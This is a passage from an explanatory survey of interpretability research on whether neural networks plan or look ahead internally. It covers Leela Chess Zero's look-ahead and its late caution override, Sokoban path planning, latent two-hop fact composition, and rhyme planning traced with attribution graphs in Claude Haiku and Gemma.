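where $\alpha$ reflects how easily the examples distinguish the intended task from its closest competitor, and $\beta$ includes the misleading pull of the instruction. A single odd instruction has a fixed cost, which the evidence from the examples eventually outweighs. The same holds if every example repeats it. If each example comes with a *different* odd instruction, the cost can grow with the number of examples, and adding more may not help.

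The harder case is a task that was absent from pretraining. A Bayesian learner that initially gives a task zero probability will never select it, however many examples it is given. Tong and colleagues argue that a model may still complete such a task if someone supplies a plan that breaks it into familiar steps. Errors then accumulate across the steps, and a single unreliable step can make the result wrong.

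The weak point is $\varepsilon$, which measures how far the actual model departs from the ideal Bayesian one. The pretraining data do not determine what the ideal learner should do on an unfamiliar instruction, so Tong and colleagues assume a particular way of extending it to such instructions, and also assume that the model stays close to that extension. They state both assumptions openly and give conditions under which the departure stays small. Whether a given language model meets those conditions depends on its weights, and cannot be determined from the theory and the training data alone.

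## A chess network that looks ahead, and sometimes ignores what it finds

A model that fits a rule to examples has everything it needs in its prompt, but the value of a chess move depends on positions that are not on the board yet. Chess programs usually deal with this by searching through possible moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions.

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, works this way too. An outer program explores lines of play and runs the network once at each new position. The network's policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. But researchers can switch off the outer program and let the policy head choose a move from a single forward pass. A bot that played like this reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players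 but far above most amateurs.

That strength could come from a huge number of rules of thumb about good moves. Hobbhahn and Peigné's comparison with a grandmaster who has one second to move would suggest this. Or the network could be working out, within the pass, some of the moves that would follow.

### Why Leela is easier to study than a language model

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried to decide between these explanations in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about as many weights as GPT-2 small, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, each with its own residual stream. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. If the network also represents future moves, the squares involved in those moves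 are the obvious place to look for them.

In Leela, attention runs in both directions between all squares, and the square where a rook will land two turns from now already has activations that researchers can patch. A language model's attention runs only backwards, and the words it has yet to write have no position in the prompt, so researchers have no equivalent place to patch. Chess is also easier to check, because a program can calculate the best line of play from a position, whereas nobody can calculate the best continuation of a paragraph. And the Leela team trained the network to play good chess, not to give researchers an algorithm to find, so it is a more natural test case than a small transformer trained on regression problems.

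### Traces of a move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which come from human games and each have a single winning first move. They threw out the puzzles that a much smaller chess network could solve, then kept only those that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook move is the third.

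Activation patching requires a second position to copy from. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues tried many small random changes to the board, such as adding a pawn, and picked one that made Leela much less likely to choose the winning move but barely affected the small network's output. A change that affects only the stronger network is more likely to involve look-ahead than an obvious threat. They then copied activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. For a move with probability $p$, the log odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

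Patching the altered square had the most effect in the early layers, and patching the square where the first move lands had the most effect in the late layers. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move also had a large effect. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In puzzles like the example, the network's choice to put a knight on g6 therefore depends on what it has stored at h4, where the rook will arrive two turns later.

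Head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, appears to be one route by which the information at h4 reaches g6, since the first move's landing square often attends strongly to the third move's. Setting this one attention score to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 scores together had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with longer lines, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is what one would expect if the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from that square.

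Finally, the researchers trained a probe that compares the activations at pairs of squares. It identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% figure depends on which puzzles were used, because Leela had solved all of them and they gave the opponent little choice of reply.

These results do not establish search in the full sense. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others, as a mesa-optimizer would under the 2019 definition. They also kept only positions that Leela solves. That was reasonable for finding the mechanism, but they could not learn how often the network looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move.

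### How far ahead, and in which positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe is less accurate for later moves. Its accuracy for the seventh move is low, though still better than on a random network, so seven moves is probably near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. L12H12 appears to carry information back from the fifth move as well as the third.

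The mechanism generalizes better to some types of position than others. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on g6, where the pawn captures the knight, and the third lands elsewhere. L12H12 matters most in puzzles of this type. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Jenner and colleagues had seen a hint of this. The first two moves shared a square in 83% of their puzzles, and the effects they measured were weaker in the rest. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that do not.

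However, the same pattern has similar effects wherever it occurs in a line. For example, L12H12 plays much the same role in a capture and follow-up at moves three to five as in one at moves one to three. Someone who knows the pattern can therefore predict roughly when this head will matter, even several moves ahead. Cruz admits that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on positions absent from the training data or on chess with slightly different rules. Changing the rules would be the better test, because patterns learned from ordinary chess would then lead to the wrong moves.

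Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line, using 609 positions in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the later moves of both lines affect the decision. But the probabilities must add up to one, so this increase would also occur if the network scored each line separately and combined the scores only in the final output.

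### Solutions that appear and then vanish

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the cases that Jenner and colleagues had set aside, in which Leela gets the puzzle wrong. They adapted the logit lens to read the network's preferred move at each layer. The usual version doesn't work on Leela because each layer rescales the whole residual stream after adding to it. Their version still runs the later layers, but removes everything those layers would add and keeps only their rescaling. The policy head then reads all 64 squares as usual. The method needs no training, which is an advantage here because a tuned lens is trained to match the final output and would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

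The moves at each layer make sense as chess. Early layers favour greedy captures, and later ones favour checks and then deeper ideas. In a tournament between the layers, layer 11 earned a rating of 1117, layer 13 earned 1670 and the full network earned 2268. The ranking of moves had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, whereas the tuned lens finds smooth convergence in language models.

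In some puzzles the winning move led in a middle layer and then lost its place. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, the player can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving her up, and mating on the next turn. The lens gives these probabilities:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 46% | 48% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
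| Queen to c8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 37% |
| Queen to d7 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 25% |

Every move except the capture leaves the player in a losing position. The network's value head estimates a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the queen retreats to c8, but its policy head ranks the retreat first.

To find out how common this is, Sandmann and colleagues applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles, but selected positions where the right first move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can follow the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They found the same forgetting in every other Leela network they checked,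 though they ran their causal experiments on only one network.

### Does the look-ahead still work?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, which suggests that the network still looks ahead in these positions. The third move's landing square again had an outsized effect in the middle layers. Zeroing the one attention score in L12H12 again cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, it lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

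It is less clear how often the middle layers depended on look-ahead to find the solution. In the table, the capture on f1 already has 46% at layer 0, long before L12H12 can contribute, presumably because early layers favour captures of any kind. To test how much look-ahead mattered, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still in first place at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 score removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other scores. When they also cut the matching score in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%.

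These are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes. They show that Leela often computes a solution by looking ahead and then plays a different move. This may not be true of all 8,648 positions, because in some of them Leela may have briefly favoured the correct move only because of a simple bias toward captures and checks.

### A late shift towards safe moves

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and most of the right moves are checks or captures. In 68.3%, the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. In 63.4%, the network still has the right move after the attention part of the last layer, so the change happens in the last MLP.

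Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they borrowed formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score a position for features such as the safety of a player's king. If $c$ is such a score, $s$ the current position and $s_m$ the position after move $m$, then the preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change in the score, weighted by the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ that the layer gives each move:

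$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr].$$

If a sacrifice lowers king safety by 50 points and a retreat raises it by 10, a layer that gives the sacrifice 80% probability and the retreat 20% scores −38. A layer with the opposite probabilities scores −2, which means it gives king safety more weight. Leela's early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The late layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

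This correlation might not be causal, so the researchers tested it by changing the network's activations. Using positions from ordinary games, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the final output respond more strongly to the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way while the network solved puzzles. Pushing at layer 13, just before most of the overriding happens, worked best. It raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, a much larger gain than pushes in random directions produced. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

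This is good evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting, but the push does more than restore answers the network had found and then dropped. With the push, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that *no* layer had solved before. The bold move is right in many puzzles, so making a network bolder should help whether or not it had already found the answer. The push also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues say they cannot describe precisely how the network implements its preference for safety.

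Leela's policy head is trained to match the moves that the outer search visits most, not to solve puzzles. To check whether training would have rewarded the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them. It gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution. The positions most likely never came up in training, which makes them out-of-distribution for Leela. Its preference for cautious moves works well in ordinary games but carries over to these rare positions, where cautious moves lose.

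### What the override does to a forecast

A forecaster who had read everything about L12H12 and expected Leela to play the winning move in these difficult puzzles would be wrong about 27% of the time across the solved and forgotten sets combined. The forecast can fail even if the account of look-ahead is entirely correct, because the output also depends on a second mechanism that the account leaves out.

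Adding "unless the solution is a sacrifice" would not repair it, because sacrifices are also common among the hard puzzles that Leela solves. The forecaster would need to know how strongly the late layers favour safe moves in a given position, and whether look-ahead has produced enough support for the winning move to outweigh that. Nobody has yet measured both well enough to predict which puzzles Leela will forget. The 71.7% recovery comes closest to a successful prediction, since the researchers chose the setting on other puzzles, but it predicts the effect of an intervention, not the behaviour of the unmodified network.

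Trusting the middle layers instead would not solve the problem. The last layer adds about 600 rating points to layer 13, so it is right far more often than it is wrong. Running the network again on the position after each candidate move would expose most of its mistakes without any tracing, because in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles the value head rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela chose. The extra forward passes would take little compute.

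Tracing explains the failure and also gives a reason for caution in interpreting failures generally, since a wrong answer from Leela does not show that it lacks the ability to find the right one. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar reports from language models in which, after a prompt gives false examples, a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but late layers replace it.

### A planner whose plan can be read

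*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a recurrent network forms plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network reuses the same layers several times before each move and carries its activations forward to the next move. The researchers found grids of activations, one value per square, in which a high value means that a box on that square will later go up, down, left or right. The weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, and when two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. By editing the grids for box and player movements, the researchers made the network take a different action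 of their choosing in 88.1% of trials. The mechanism also implies that the network takes whichever path connects first, even if it is longer. To test this, they started the network with two half-built paths, of 13 and 7 steps, each two squares from completion, and it took the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares from completion, it took the shorter one. On boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, long paths faded before they connected. Strengthening the weights that maintain the paths by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, where it had failed on anything above 15 × 15. These successful predictions on inputs unlike the training data came from knowing how paths compete as well as how they grow. The account does not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the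 plan.

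## Combining two facts without writing out the steps

Some questions depend on a fact they don't mention. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Unless it writes out "Texas" first or has memorized the answer to the whole question, it has to take both steps within one forward pass. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning.

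### The step through Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the sentence with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal features influence one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to respond to one recognizable concept. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together favour "Austin". The model also has a shortcut to the answer that doesn't go through Texas.

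The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

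If the answer depends on Texas, replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had used only the shortcut, the answer would have stayed "Austin".

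The result is clear, but it comes from one sentence that Lindsey and colleagues chose because the method worked on it. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic researchers tested the idea more systematically in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each word, they found the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They then swapped the direction for an unspoken middle step with the direction for an alternative. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

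In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the middle steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that exchanging the middle steps changed the answer directly, both exchanges should work at the same depth.

The failed trials are harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut or the direction may just have captured the concept badly. In a related test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, and the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials. The failures were concentrated in trials where the original direction had been only weakly active before the swap.

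These experiments predict what a model will do after someone changes its activations, but not which new two-step questions an unmodified model will answer correctly. That is difficult to study in a commercial model because outsiders don't know which facts and combinations of facts were in its training data.

### Composition and comparison in a small network

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. For their composition task, they created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Two facts can be chained if one ends where the other begins. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. In symbols,

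$$(h, r_1, b)\ \text{and}\ (b, r_2, t)\ \Rightarrow\ (h, r_1, r_2, t).$$

The network receives $h$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ (Barack, wife, birth year) and has to produce $t$ (1964). The bridge entity $b$ (Michelle) does not appear in the question.

The training data included every individual fact, but the two-step examples drew on only 95% of them. I will call these paired facts and the other 5% isolated facts. In-distribution test questions were new combinations of paired facts, and out-of-distribution questions combined isolated facts, which the network had learned only individually.

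After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right but no more than 9.2% of new combinations of paired facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it for roughly 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100%. Generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero even after two million steps.

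In the comparison task, the network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and had to classify one entity's value as lower than, equal to or higher than another's. This time 10% of the facts were isolated. The network again generalized late, but unlike before, it also generalized to the isolated facts.

Both tasks require the network to recall two facts and combine them, so it isn't obvious why the network generalizes on only one of them. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to investigate why.

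In the composition circuit, the lower layers of the eight-layer network look up Barack's wife and store "Michelle" at the position of the word "wife". They also carry the birth-year relation forward at the position of "birth year". Both are in place by layer 5, and the upper layers combine them to retrieve 1964. Patching the layer-5 state at "wife" had little effect on the answer when the network had just fitted its training data, but a large effect after grokking. Before grokking, the network was probably memorizing whole questions.

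"Michelle" becomes available only at layer 5. The lower layers may well contain Michelle's birth year, but the computation has already passed them and cannot go back. Hobbhahn and Peigné thought this same restriction would make search inefficient in a transformer. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact. Training favours storing a copy there only if the fact has served as the second step in a training example, and an isolated fact never has. Wang and colleagues confirmed that on isolated facts the layer-5 states still held the right bridge entity and relation, so the failure had to occur in later layers.

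The comparison circuit looks up both facts at the same time. To compare two people's ages, the lower layers retrieve each age at that person's position, and the upper layers compare the two numbers. The upper layers don't need to store anyone's age, so one copy of each fact is enough. The network already has that copy for isolated facts because it learned them as single facts.

The same account explains why grokking happens. The main composition run had 7.2 two-step training examples for every paired fact, or about 274,000 in total. A network that memorizes them all has to store roughly 314,000 items, including the single facts. A network that composes needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training penalizes large weights (a technique called weight decay), which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer items. If this explanation is right, a stronger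 penalty should bring generalization sooner, and Wang and colleagues found that it did.

Wang and colleagues also predicted that the network would generalize better if its upper layers could use the facts stored in its lower ones. To test this, they made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so that whatever the lower layers learned was also available higher up. The network did learn to combine isolated facts, although much more slowly than it learned to combine paired ones. This strongly supports the explanation, since the change added no new facts or training examples. But the prediction was about a redesigned network, and they already knew about the original network's failure when they proposed the redesign.

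### Which fact has to be familiar?

More specifically, the circuit implies that an isolated fact should still work as the first step, because the lower layers contain it, and should fail only as the second. Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions used isolated facts for both steps, so they could not separate the two cases.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the composition experiment with all four combinations of paired and isolated facts. They also trained networks with shared weights on both invented symbols and natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

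| First fact | Second fact | Standard network, symbols | Shared weights, symbols | Shared weights, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Paired | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Paired | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Paired | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The standard network fails where the circuit implies it should, but the delay in the second row needs explaining, because the lower layers had learned the isolated facts early on. Zhang and colleagues took the layer-5 state for a bridge entity from a single-fact question and copied it into a two-step question with the same bridge entity. Early in training, the network usually could not use the copied state. Later it could, first with states from paired facts and then with states from isolated ones, and accuracy on the matching questions improved at about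 the same times. So the lower layers have to both find Michelle and represent her in the same way whichever fact led to her.

A similar format problem affects the second step. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers are not trained to look up a fact about a bridge entity. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, supplied as internal states instead of words, accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. They also compared the layer-5 state for a bridge entity with the layer-1 state when the same entity appears as a word in the input. The similarity was about zero in the standard network and 0.81 in the one with shared weights, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

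Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion with little tracing. They predicted which held-out questions a network should answer under each of three algorithms: memorizing every two-step answer, learning each fact twice (once for each step), or learning each fact once and reusing it. They then trained small transformers on facts about fictional people, holding out questions in seven ways. The results always fitted learning each fact twice, as did the amount of information that networks of different sizes could store. When the networks wrote out the middle step, they appeared to learn each fact only once.

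Johnston and colleagues could not find the middle step with probes, even in networks that generalized as if they were using it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on probes to detect hidden reasoning. Johnston and colleagues favour an algorithm in which a fact can serve as a first step only if it appeared as one in training, but Zhang and colleagues' network eventually used isolated facts as first steps. The two studies used different data and network sizes, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

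If the difficulty lies in how facts are presented during training, changing the data might fix it without changing the architecture. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) added a second version of each individual fact to the training data, using a meaningless placeholder to move the fact's relation to the position that the second relation has in a two-step question. They added no two-step examples with isolated facts. In a smaller version of the original task, accuracy on combinations of isolated facts rose from close to zero to 100%.

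However, the repair failed when they shifted the isolated facts but not the paired ones, so presenting a fact in the right position isn't enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the paired facts connect the new format to the skill of composing, which the isolated facts can then share. They could infer from the circuit where to intervene, but not that they would need to shift the paired facts too.

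Sharing weights may also allow longer chains. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. According to Venuto and Venuto's summary of this work, such transformers can combine isolated facts, and can handle more steps than they were trained on if the layers are repeated more times.

### Does the same explanation fit larger language models?

The same basic failure occurs in natural language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including who each person's friend and enemy were. A typical model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about people who had never appeared in a two-step example, but only about 1% of two-step questions about them. Adding two-step examples about some people raised accuracy on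 new two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%, but did not improve accuracy for people who appeared in none of the examples. A model built like Llama 3 behaved similarly.

The models discussed so far are small and were trained on artificial text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples and the cities where they were born. The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the middle step. When they had to answer without writing it out, they did no better than chance on new combinations.

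Balesni and colleagues tested the storage explanation directly. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts by updating only its lower layers, and on the second facts by updating only higher layers, so that each fact was where a two-step lookup would need it. The model still failed. They also point out that if facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the model should have succeeded on those if order were the only obstacle.

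This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a fact only has to be in a late enough layer. The failure could still come from a difference in format. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model represents "Hay", one of their fictional spouses, differently when the name is an answer and when it starts a new lookup. Zhang and colleagues measured such a mismatch in their small network, but nobody has shown that it causes the failure in Llama or GPT-4o.

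Llama 3 8B did better when only the first fact was new. After learning which programming language a fictional person preferred, it could sometimes name that language's creator without writing out the middle step. Its accuracy on such questions averaged about 20% over 17 sets of facts. We would expect this from the small-network results if the model had often used the well-known second facts as second steps during pretraining, but nobody has checked whether it had.

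Another experiment imitated the effect of sharing weights across layers in a pretrained model. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), researchers took a state from a later layer, where the model had already found the bridge entity, and inserted it into an earlier layer of the same model. Venuto and Venuto report that this recovered the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that the model had previously failed. The model evidently had the missing fact, but in layers that the computation had already passed by the time it found the bridge entity.

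A model can answer a real-world question correctly without combining two facts if the starting point and the answer appeared together in its training text. For example, a model trained on many texts about Dallas and Austin might complete the sentence without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues avoided the same problem by using fictional people, so even their 20% result is good evidence that a language model can combine separately learned facts in one pass.

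Missing copies of facts cannot explain every failure, because models also fail when the prompt contains all the facts they need, so they don't have to store them in any layer. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on short prompts that give three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Even among models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

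For facts that a model does have to store, the small-network results suggest that the model will probably fail a new two-step question if the second fact it needs never served as a second step in training. Karmim and colleagues could apply this rule because they wrote the training text themselves. The trace through Texas shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can look up the capital of Texas as a second step, but it doesn't show whether the model can do the same for a more obscure region.

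## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When a model answers a two-step question, the middle step happens inside a single forward pass and doesn't appear in the output, but a line of verse takes one pass per token. To end the line on a good rhyme, the model might choose the last word before it starts writing the line. It might instead improvise, choosing a rhyme only when the line is nearly over. Either method can produce a good couplet, so we can't tell from the couplet which one the model used.

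Unlike Leela's chess network, the model has no positions for what comes later, so if it chooses a rhyme early, it has to store the choice at a position it has already reached. Attention heads can read from that position in later passes, so every word after the line break could depend on a rhyme chosen there.

### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, the kind of diagram they used to trace the step through Texas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features that stay at zero most of the time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs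 at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the real MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes the substitute for differing from the real output and for having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

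These errors accumulate from layer to layer if the substitute simply replaces the MLPs. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was very confident.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, measure what the substitute misses at each layer and position, and add the missing amounts back as error terms. They also hold the attention weights and the factors that rescale the activations at their values from that run. The corrected substitute reproduces the original output exactly, but partly through error terms that nobody can interpret.

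With attention and rescaling fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple addition. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ depends on the weights and the fixed attention. The total input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "rabbit" receives 3 from a feature for rhymes with "it", 1 from a feature for "carrot" and 0.5 from error terms. Its total input is 4.5, and two thirds of that comes from the rhyme.

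Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the ones that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which explain about 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. They label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

The finished graph describes only one prompt. On another prompt, different features are active, attention heads attend to different words and the error terms change, so every number in the example could differ. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for general rules in the substitute model's weights, which are the same for all prompts. This is difficult because a strong connection has no effect in practice if the two features it joins are never active together.

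A graph can also be incomplete or wrong about its own prompt. Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show what a head copied but not why the head attended there, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The substitute model may also reach the right output through different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of prompts, and report that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

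### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break then helped to produce the last word of the second line.

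When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the original model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, because the comparison introduced by "like" suits a rabbit but not a habit. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which fits this explanation.

They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, at each token in turn. This affected the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent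 the animal as well as the word.

Forecasting how a poem will end is harder when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so someone reading the features at the line break could forecast the ending of about half the poems at best. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned a word in advance.

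Having two candidate rhymes active at once is closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer than storing a single answer would be. But the experiments don't show that Haiku compares the lines each candidate would lead to. It may just pick the candidate with the stronger features.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. They can use open models instead. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for these models.

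In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well as Haiku's line.

They counted a feature as evidence that the model had planned this only if it met two criteria. First, the feature must encode a word still to come, which they checked by applying the logit lens to the feature's output. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the future word, and remove that word from the output. They checked every step of Gemma's line and found no feature that met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote it, so the model seems to have improvised.

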